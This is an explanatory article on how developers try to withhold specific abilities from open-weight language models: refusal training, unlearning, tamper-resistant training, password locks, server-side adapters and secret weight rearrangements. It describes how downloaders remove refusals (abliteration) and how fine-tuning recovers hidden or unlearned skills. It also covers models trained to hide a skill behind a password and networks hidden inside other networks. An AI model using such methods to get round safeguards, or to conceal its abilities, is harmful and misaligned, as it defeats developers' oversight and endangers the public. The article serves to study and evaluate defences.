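# Capability gating in open-weight language models: keeping specific abilities private while releasing the weights

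## What it means to release weights and hold back an ability

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly all of its abilities are stored in its weights, or parameters, which are the millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Capability gating means limiting one of a model's abilities to authorised users while leaving the rest open to everyone. A developer might publish a model that writes code and summarises papers, but let only vetted laboratories use its advanced virology abilities.

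Open weights do not make a model fully open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frontier models called "open source" come without their training data or training pipeline. The weights alone are still useful. Outside researchers can audit the model and study its internals, which a text interface does not allow. Organisations with sensitive records can run it on their own premises, and security teams can adapt it to look for flaws in their own systems. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, also raises a concern about power: without strong open models, expertise in training and deployment could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

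The main objection to releasing weights is that a developer cannot take them back. A developer who withholds them can still release them later. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities, especially in hacking. The risk also crosses borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

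By autumn 2026, companies with money at stake were arguing about this in public. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells access to its own closed model, Claude. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. The companies dispute the technical premise less than the policy. Z.ai co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, and accepts there that malicious users can strip out a model's safety features and retrain it for dangerous purposes.

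If capability gating worked, it would ease some of the dispute over releasing weights, since most people who download a model have no use for its hazardous skills. Defence is a harder case, because a security team looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same skill that a cautious developer would most like to withhold.

### What a downloader can do

Someone who uses a closed model through a website or an API (a programming interface to the developer's servers) sends text and gets text back. The developer can screen and log each request, replace the model, or close the user's account. These controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

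*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of releasing weights. Many developers surround a model with separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers, but a person running the model at home can leave them off. That person can also read every parameter, watch every intermediate calculation, and retrain the model on any data. Thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions that someone has retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. Nobody can revoke a person's access to weights they have already downloaded. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads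 a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Some companies let customers retrain a model that stays on the company's servers, so being able to retrain a model does not by itself distinguish the two situations. Thinking Machines notes that it can still monitor what people do on its own service, keep guardrails in place and revoke access.

How much skill this takes depends on the model. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But they also point out that once one capable group has made an unsafe version, it can share copies with everyone else.

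A downloader is a person who has the public weights but no authorisation, and is the adversary that capability gating must withstand. Recovery means bringing back a withheld ability by retraining or otherwise changing those weights. Tamper resistance is how much data, computing and skill recovery requires.

### The parts of a model, and how training changes them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main parts. The first part contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head lets a token's list draw information from other tokens in the text. The second part, the feed-forward block, then processes each token's list separately. It contains thousands of neurons,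 which are units with one set of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights each. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with many blocks, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, so most of the model is unused at any moment. Experts seem like a good place to keep a removable skill because they are already separate pieces.

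During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program scores the prediction. The score, called the training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, about 2.3 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over an enormous body of text in a long first stage called pretraining.

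Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It can change every parameter, or it can leave the original ones frozen and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the originals when the model runs. For a model with 650 million parameters, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts an adapter with 1% as many parameters at about 11 mebibytes, the size of a few photographs.

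Fine-tuning for one purpose tends to disturb everything else, so developers often add a KL penalty to the loss. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one model's predictions drift from another's. If P is the original model's set of probabilities for the next token and Q the altered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible next tokens x. The value is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. A developer who adds it to the loss, multiplied by some chosen strength, makes the training program pay for every change in behaviour on ordinary text. That is useful for gating, where the aim is to alter one skill and leave the public part of the model alone.

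### What counts as gating

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. To gate a capability, a developer must ensure that the public model, which anyone can download, lacks it, while some authorised party has a full model that can still do the task.

Deleting an ability from a model counts as gating only if the developer keeps the original, because otherwise nobody has the full model. The difference matters because so much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but somebody trying to make a virus evade immunity might want it too, and a developer cannot tell the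 two apart from the wording of the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that removing the knowledge outright could leave a model useless to legitimate researchers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed keeping both versions of hosted models, so that everyday users get the one without the knowledge and approved virologists or security professionals get the unrestricted one.

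Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials whenever a conversation turns to a sensitive subject. This suits a hosted service, but nobody is there to check credentials when someone runs a downloaded model. The restriction therefore has to be part of the release itself, where it can go in three places.

A developer can hold back an ability by training the model to decline certain requests, or to perform badly unless the prompt includes a password. The weights still contain the ability, and only this training prevents people who download them from using it.

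A developer can publish all of a model's weights and still hold back an ability by keeping secret how to rearrange them. In the tiered language model that El Feghali and colleagues propose, the public file works as an ordinary model. Swapping certain attention heads and neurons according to a secret list turns it into a different model with an extra skill.

Or the restriction can consist of something left out of the file. The developer deletes a module or some experts before publication, keeps back a LoRA adapter, or trains the public model on data without the sensitive subject. No amount of searching will turn up numbers that are not there, which is the great attraction. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding learned parameters undercuts the purpose of an open release, and that handing those parameters securely to authorised users gets harder as models and access levels multiply.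 For most of the people who download a model the first complaint seems weak to me​​​​​​​​

A public model without an advanced virology module still has all the parameters it needs for everything else.

Unlearning changes a finished model's parameters so that it no longer shows some knowledge. It is harder to classify because it is meant to remove the knowledge, but Wybitul notes that many of the methods mask it rather than remove it. Those methods restrict only the model's behaviour.

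### Unlocking an ability and teaching it afresh

If a downloader fine-tunes a public model and the withheld skill appears, either the fine-tuning unlocked a skill already in the weights or its data taught the skill from scratch. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether training raises the likelihood of behaviour the model could already reach, which is unlocking, or widens the set of behaviours it can produce, which is teaching.

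A model that hides a skill and a model that never had it may both score zero at first, and both may improve with more data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that they differ in how much data and computing they need. A hidden skill may surface with very little of either, within reach of people with few resources, whereas a missing one has to be learned from the training examples. The paper proposes a measure that adds up, over all the examples, how much worse the model predicts each one on first sight than the finished model predicts fresh examples of the same kind. The total is small if a few examples are enough to bring the loss down, and large if the model has to learn a whole subject. Early gains need careful interpretation, because the model may only be learning the format of the answers.

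If a skill is easy to recover, therefore, the restriction probably only hid it. Techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse have often failed in this way, and fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

No gating method can stop someone with suitable data and enough computing power from teaching a downloaded model the withheld ability. This is true even if the model was never trained on the subject, because the downloader starts with a model that can already read, reason and follow instructions. Roland and colleagues expect an adversary with substantially more data or computing power than their test allowed to partly recover the ability even from models whose developers filtered the training data. At most, gating can make recovering an ability take as much data and computing power as teaching it to a model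 that never had it.

Fine-tuning a model to restore a withheld ability may not be very expensive. Casper and colleagues observe that an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding good training data is a serious obstacle. It could be for a rare laboratory technique, but it probably isn't for material that anyone can collect from the web.

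### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

Researchers cannot publish a test made of real weapons instructions, so many use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for Li and colleagues. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or part of it. The original paper counted 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a set of 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

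Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average, and a score of 30% reflects far less knowledge than it would in a school exam. Guessing will score between roughly 23% and 27% on the biology questions 95% of the time, and between about 21% and 29% on the chemistry questions, where the range is wider because the set is much smaller. Before any unlearning, the open model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% in biology but only 42.9% in cybersecurity, so its cybersecurity score had much less room to fall.

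There is some evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more sensitive material. Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. When they privately tested two models on these questions, before and after unlearning, accuracy was similar to that on the public ones. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A low score suggests that the knowledge is missing, but a model can know more than its answers show. For open weights, the score after a determined attempt to recover the knowledge is therefore more informative. A score well below 25% is also suspicious, because avoiding the right answer that consistently takes some ability to recognise it.

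## Refusals, unlearning and passwords in the prompt

Refusal training is the most common way to restrict a language model. A developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers in which the refusal is labeled as better. The knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who downloads them can try to undo the training.

Refusals are a poor way to gate abilities in an open-weight model because users can remove them. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. This is the basis of a technique called abliteration, and tools such as Heretic now strip refusals from mainstream models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored",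 according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). One current example is a version of GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model behind September's dispute, which refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests by its creator's own tests. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool just "turns a model into an answering machine", which is a fair defence of many of its users.

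People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals with little loss of quality. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. The researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, choosing the most harmful result could mean choosing a badly damaged model. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how fully, specifically and convincingly they answered dangerous requests.

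A larger model did no better in a smaller trial. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, so someone who downloads a model may accidentally remove some of the protection. Refusal training is still useful in a public model because most people never tamper with it, but it does almost nothing to keep an ability from someone who wants it.

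### Unlearning by scrambling hidden states

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The best-known method for hazardous subjects is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with the WMDP test. The developer needs two collections of text: a forget set, such as papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set of ordinary writing, such as Wikipedia articles. RMU then changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text.

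Let h(x) be the hidden state that the model under training produces for a text x at some chosen layer, and h₀(x) the one that the original model produces. Let u be a direction picked at random and then fixed, and c a number that sets how far along it to go. Training lowers

L = E[ ‖h(x) − c·u‖² ] over the forget set + α · E[ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ] over the retain set.

E denotes an average, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The retain term is zero if ordinary text produces the same hidden states as before unlearning. The forget term shrinks as the hidden states on hazardous text approach one meaningless point. The later layers therefore receive something close to noise when a question concerns dangerous biology, and the model answers as though it were guessing. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower the WMDP biology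 score without greatly reducing general knowledge, but that its changes to the weights are hard to interpret.

Neither term requires removing the facts from the weights. A model could satisfy both by learning to recognise hazardous text and scramble its hidden states in response, while other layers still stored the facts. Tests that use access to the weights suggest that something like this happens.

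In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight stages of training with each method. Adding one model that another team had already released gave them 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five through the wording of the prompt alone and six by changing the weights or the hidden states. The table gives results for five of the methods. Representation rerouting and Erasure of Language Memory are alternatives to RMU, and gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well. The next part of this section explains TAR. The last column is a score out of 1 for long written answers.

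| Model | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

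An attacker limited to prompts could raise RMU's score only from 26% to 34%, so the method gives a hosted model some protection, but an attacker with the weights could raise it to 57%. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples added more than 25 percentage points to the score for six of the eight methods.

The attacks meant to restore the knowledge trained the model on excerpts from biology papers, while the harmless fine-tuning used Wikipedia text. The model could hardly have learned the subject from so few excerpts, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in its weights. Che and colleagues used only one base model, and others may behave differently, but the gap between what unlearning hides and what it removes is too large to be due to chance.

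Che and colleagues scored each method by taking the fall in the model's WMDP score, subtracting the fall in its general ability, and dividing the result by the fall that would have brought WMDP down to guessing. A perfect method scores 1. Representation rerouting scored 0.96 and RMU 0.84, but these scores are for models that nobody had yet attacked, so a developer who used them to choose a method for an open release could easily pick the wrong one.

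RMU is still a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) treats a WMDP score of about 25%, the level expected from guessing, as ideal and reports a method that beats RMU on both WMDP and general knowledge. Training against the hazardous text, or training the model towards maximum uncertainty about it, also brought WMDP scores close to guessing but substantially reduced general knowledge.

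Multiple-choice scores can also make unlearning look more thorough than it is. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) removed the answer options from the WMDP biology questions and had models write their own answers. After RMU, Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.4% correctly, down from 42.7%. It almost never refused, and 91.2% of its answers were wrong. But a wrong answer can still contain a usable procedure or quantity. Three language models judged the responses, and at least one found actionable detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's responses. On the 142 questions whose correct answer was actionable, the share was 38.7%. These figures may be too high, since one judge was enough to flag a response.

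### Training against simulated tampering

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a developer can try making resistance to fine-tuning part of the training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known attempt, TAR. At each round, the training program picks an attack from a prepared collection and runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current model. It measures how harmful the attacked model has become. Then it adjusts the parameters from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and A for the collection of attacks, the program lowers

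L(θ) = E[ harm( attack(θ) ) ], averaged over attacks drawn from A.

Ordinary refusal training lowers the harm of the current model, harm(θ), but does not account for how one more training step would change it. TAR searches for parameters from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Its weakness is that the developer has to choose the attacks in the collection A in advance, while a downloader can choose an attack after seeing the model.

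The 2024 TAR paper tested the method against 26 attackers in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, mostly with 500 fine-tuning steps. TAR withstood a wide range of them, while most attackers defeated the older safeguards. The paper also reported weak spots, with resistance varying when attackers trained a small set of parameters instead of the whole model, or when they used learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) outside the range used in TAR's training.

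Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report new defences resisting thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. When independent teams tested such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. One reason is that an attack's success can depend on small choices, such as the learning rate, and the inventors of a defence may not try the choices that break it. Hossain and colleagues write that unreliable testing has already led to "contested and overturned conclusions" in this field. Che and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who tested durability in 2024 and found that defences built specifically to resist tampering were easy to undo.

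Part of TAR's apparent resistance to tampering may be due to general damage to the model, since a model that answers almost everything badly will also answer questions about pathogens badly. In the table, the best tampering attack raised its WMDP score only from 28% to 36%, far less than for any other method. But its score for long answers had fallen to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled with basic fluency. They gave it 0.09 on their combined measure and called its robustness "unremarkable".

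Hossain and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a version of TAR built to preserve refusals. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's, but before any tampering it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

They then trained 21 defended models themselves, applying seven defences to each of three base models. None withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. TAR reduced the average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Several of these defences had been meant for milder conditions, so the team also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Careful tuning of the defence helped against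 this attack, and a method called Booster cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. That could matter to a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers and wants to limit the damage from a few bad examples. But someone who downloads the weights chooses the number of steps and the share of harmful data, and every version of the defences tuned this way still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

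Little has changed since. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both vulnerable. Casper and colleagues think defenses could improve by training against more varied attacks or by starting during pretraining, but they acknowledge that methods applied to a finished model may have fundamental limits. For now, TAR slows recovery somewhat but reduces general ability more than most developers would accept.

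### Password-locked models

Refusal training and unlearning produce only a public model, so the developer has to keep the unrestricted version separately. A password lock would put both versions in one file. The model performs badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, so an authorised user needs only the phrase.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for a different reason, to learn whether safety testers could uncover a skill that a model was hiding. They hid skills behind a password and tried to recover them without it, so any skill they recovered also counts as a failure of the lock.

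The locking works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune a capable model to do a task as well as it can. For programming they used DeepSeek-7B-Coder.
2. They fine-tune a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, to imitate the capable one. It makes a real attempt at each problem but mostly gets it wrong.
3. They build a training set in which problems appear in two forms. A problem without the password comes with the weak model's answer. A problem with the password before and after it comes with the strong model's answer.
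4. They train a fresh copy of the original capable model on this set, until it imitates the weak model by default and the strong one when it sees the password.

The default password was an innocent-looking sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The prompt contained a wrong password in 80% of the examples with weak answers, so that the model would learn to respond to the correct password rather than to any odd sentence.

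The team locked four realistic skills: writing programs (3,837 problems), solving math problems (12,500), explaining the bug in faulty code (3,726), and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test (15,439). They used a fifth task, in which a small model applied chains of simple functions to numbers, for experiments that would have taken too much compute with full-size models.

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. They suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. Judged by how much data recovery took, the demonstrations unlocked a skill rather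 than taught one, since a single example is too little to teach programming.

Recovery also spread across subjects. Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored ability in the others, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one helped restore the other. This usually happened even when each subject had its own password, though results varied between subjects on MMLU. This is a problem for a developer who wants to sell or grant abilities separately, because a downloader with good examples of a harmless locked skill may be able to unlock a dangerous one by training on them.

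Some attempts to unlock the model fell short. For explaining faulty code, training on reference answers never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password. It probably could not imitate those answers well, since training on answers from the strong model itself closed the gap. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, also left performance below that level, however many the researchers used.

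They also tried recovery without demonstrations, for cases where someone can recognise a correct answer but cannot produce one. The model attempts many problems, and the training program rewards its successes. This recovered most of the hidden skill for programming and for explaining faulty code. It worked poorly for mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never reaches a correct solution, so there was little to reward. The method failed altogether when the locked model produced random tokens by default. That kind of lock still offers little protection against demonstrations, which worked only slightly less efficiently on it.

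The researchers added the lock in these experiments at the end, by fine-tuning, which may leave only a shallow change. To test whether this made the lock easier to remove, they trained models of 18 million parameters on the small function task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models still worked, and although it took two to four times as much data, the total remained small. It is unknown whether the same ratio would hold for a large language model.

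The failures all came from poor demonstrations or from a lack of successes to reward. A password lock might therefore hold for a while if no available teacher had the hidden skill, but it would hold much less well if people could get demonstrations from published papers or other models.

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to harden their locks. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a later attempt by Hofstätter and colleagues, who combined a password with circuit breaking, the technique listed as representation rerouting in the table above. This made the hidden skill harder to bring out but damaged the model's other abilities. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning undid representation rerouting when it was used on its own.

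### Keys, adapters and markers on a server

Several groups have proposed similar locks as products, mainly so that companies can charge for premium features. With the key prompts of Tang and colleagues (2024), the model refuses unless the user's prompt includes a key. SudoLM, also from 2024, trains a model to share restricted knowledge only with users who supply a key. The main difference from the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues is that an unauthorised user sees an open refusal instead of a poor attempt. According to He and colleagues, the work of both Tang's and Greenblatt's groups is evidence that fine-tuning can reactivate the locked features.

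Locket, a system by He and colleagues, does not use secret phrases, because customers can guess them or pass them on. Instead, the company identifies customers by login. For each premium feature, it trains a LoRA adapter that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for all the features the customer has not paid for.

Each adapter is trained with a KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour on general questions close to the original. For the locked feature, the training program searches for the disturbance to the model's hidden states that would do most to make a proper answer more likely, and trains the adapter to refuse despite it. This is meant to prepare the model for cleverly worded prompts.

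At first, adding several such adapters together made their refusals reinforce one another until the model apologised in reply to everything. He and colleagues solved this by measuring how strongly each adapter can change the signal at a given layer. If the combined adapter's strength exceeds a set fraction of the strongest single adapter's, they scale the combined adapter down.

In the Locket paper's tests, the method refused every request for a locked feature and reduced performance on the remaining features by at most 7%. No prompt attack succeeded more than 5% of the time, whereas attacks on a password-locked model succeeded up to 97% of the time. The password method also worked poorly with several locks at once. With mathematics and database queries both locked in DeepSeek-7B-Math, the model still solved 35% of the mathematics problems without authorisation, compared with 40% when nothing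 was locked.

These are good results for a hosted service, but Locket doesn't restrict someone who downloads the weights. The base model has the full ability, and the adapters that restrict it are separate files that anyone running the model themselves can leave off. If the developer published the weights with the adapters already merged in, this would be another form of refusal training. The Locket paper doesn't claim to protect downloaded models, since it assumes that customers reach the model only through the company's server and cannot fine-tune it.

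Token Inoculation, which Lee and colleagues published in July 2026, depends on the server in another way. It begins with an extra round of pretraining on papers about hazardous biology. A program scores each sentence for hazard and places a special marker token before those above a threshold, about 40% of the collection. Fine-tuning then uses two versions of the same hazardous questions, one with the marker directly before a hazardous answer and one with a refusal and no marker. In deployment, the server never adds the marker, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

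Token Inoculation aims to keep the model answering harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, it cut the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refuses instead of picking an option. The average on general questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9% but lowered the general average to 47.9%. With RMU, the model scored 22.9% on WMDP and averaged 72.7% on general questions.

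Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more selectively when it has the knowledge it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked training data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

Customers gain nothing by typing the marker into a question. When the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) converted it to the special token, refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. If the company ships a tokenizer without the marker, the typed text splits into five ordinary tokens, and refusals reach 97.3%.

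All of this protection depends on the server. Lee and colleagues write that an adversary who holds the weights is outside their threat model. Anyone who downloads the weights controls the tokenizer and every token the model receives, including the one just before the answer. In one respect, an open release would also be worse than releasing a model with no lock, because the method deliberately trains the model on hazardous answers as well as refusals.

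### Why a credential in the input fails with public weights

On a server, a password can be a reasonable control. The company can limit the number of guesses, watch for a phrase that hundreds of accounts suddenly share, and change the password. But anyone with the weights can test guesses in private for as long as they like. He et al. add that people can extract a password from the weights and share it. The shared password then unlocks every copy of that release.

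Someone who downloads a password-locked model may not need the password to get its strong answers. A password can protect an encrypted file because the contents are unreadable without it, but no part of a password-locked model is encrypted. The same readable parameters produce both the weak and the strong answers, and the password only makes the model more likely to give the strong ones. Greenblatt and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few good answers has the same effect, so a longer or more closely guarded password does not protect against it.

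The strongest defence against someone reading the password from the weights is to build a cryptographic password check into the transformer's calculations. Even someone who reads every weight then cannot work out the password. However, the check protects the password better than it protects the skill, which is still in the published parameters.

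## How a secret rearrangement of the weights can hold a private skill

A tiered language model (TLM) puts the secret in the arrangement of its weights instead of in the prompt. The published weights are the public configuration. Authorised users also receive a key, which lists the heads and neurons to swap. Making those swaps produces the keyed configuration, which has the extra skill.

El Feghali and colleagues at the Montreal AI institute Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow Research published the design in June 2026. They trained versions with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In their tests, the keyed configuration could learn Spanish, learn to follow instructions or memorise invented biographies, while the public configuration did not. An unusual training method made this possible.

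### Two networks in one set of numbers

The closest forerunner of the TLM is TrojanNet, an ordinary image classifier with a second network hidden inside it, which Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) introduced in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*. In the espionage scenario they had in mind, a spy at a technology company publishes a harmless-looking model, and an accomplice with the key extracts a stolen model from the same file.

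In TrojanNet the key is short enough to memorise. A program scrambles it with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number, and uses the result to generate a different shuffle for each layer. The shuffle moves individual weights around within the layer. If w is a layer's list of d weights and π is the shuffle, the hidden network has the weights

w_π = ( w_π(1), w_π(2), …, w_π(d) ).

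At each training step, the program runs some public images through the network as it stands and some secret images through the shuffled network. It then adds the two losses:

L = L_public(w) + L_secret(w_π).

To train the secret network, the program computes the gradient for the shuffled weights and then reverses the shuffle so that each correction is applied to the right weight. The two networks use all the same weights but share no intermediate calculations.

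Hiding extra skills in the same weights reduces accuracy only slightly. Guo and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 26 million parameters. Trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it classified 94.45% of test images correctly. Its CIFAR-10 score was 94.33% when the same weights also held a classifier for the hundred categories of CIFAR-100, and 93.83% when they held four different tasks in four arrangements. Guo and colleagues attribute the small loss to spare capacity, and a smaller network did lose more accuracy as they added keys.

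They also proved that deciding whether any shuffle of a given network does well on a given task is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, although particular cases may be easy. In another experiment, they took a network trained only on CIFAR-100 and reordered its weights to match, as closely as possible, those of a separate network trained on CIFAR-10. The reordered network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, even though nobody had hidden anything in it. With millions of individual weights to reorder, a shuffle can imitate a separate network, and most of the information is then in the shuffle.

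A TLM's key has much less freedom, because it moves whole attention heads and neurons and leaves about 95% of the parameters in place. The private skill therefore has to be trained into the values of the weights. The purpose also differs, since a TLM's developer announces that a restricted configuration exists and hides only how to reach it.

Researchers had applied hidden arrangements to transformers before TLMs. *TokenMark* (2024) describes a way to embed two sets of weights in one transformer and activate one of them by reordering the features that the model processes. The aim was watermarking, which lets a company prove that a model is its own.

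### What the key moves

A neuron in a feed-forward block multiplies the incoming list of numbers by its incoming weights, adds a constant called the bias, applies a simple fixed function, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights. The block adds up the contributions of all its neurons. For an input x,

F(x) = Σ v_j · σ( u_j · x + b_j ),

where u_j holds neuron j's incoming weights, b_j is its bias, v_j holds its outgoing weights and σ is the fixed function. A neuron swap exchanges all three, u, b and v, with those of a neuron in another layer.

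An attention head has four groups of weights. Two determine which other tokens the head draws on, and two determine what it takes from them and how it adds this to the current token's list of numbers. A head swap exchanges all four groups with those of a head in another layer. Both kinds of swap move weights without changing their values.

McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a small model from the same research group, has 16 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons each. It represents each token as a list of 384 numbers, so each neuron has 384 incoming weights, one bias and 384 outgoing weights. A key for this model is a long list of swaps, which might include exchanging neuron 17 in layer 3 with neuron 2,950 in layer 11. Applying the key a second time returns every part to its original place and restores the public configuration bit for bit. McGill-NLP publishes the key with the weights so that researchers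 can study both configurations, but a developer protecting a private skill would keep the key secret.

Swapping two neurons in the same layer would achieve nothing, because the block would add up the same contributions in a different order and get the same total. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe this property for many kinds of network in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping attention heads within a layer has no effect either, because the layer also sums their outputs, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains. Moving a neuron to another layer does change the calculation, because the neuron then receives lists from an earlier or later stage of processing and its contribution enters the model at a different point.

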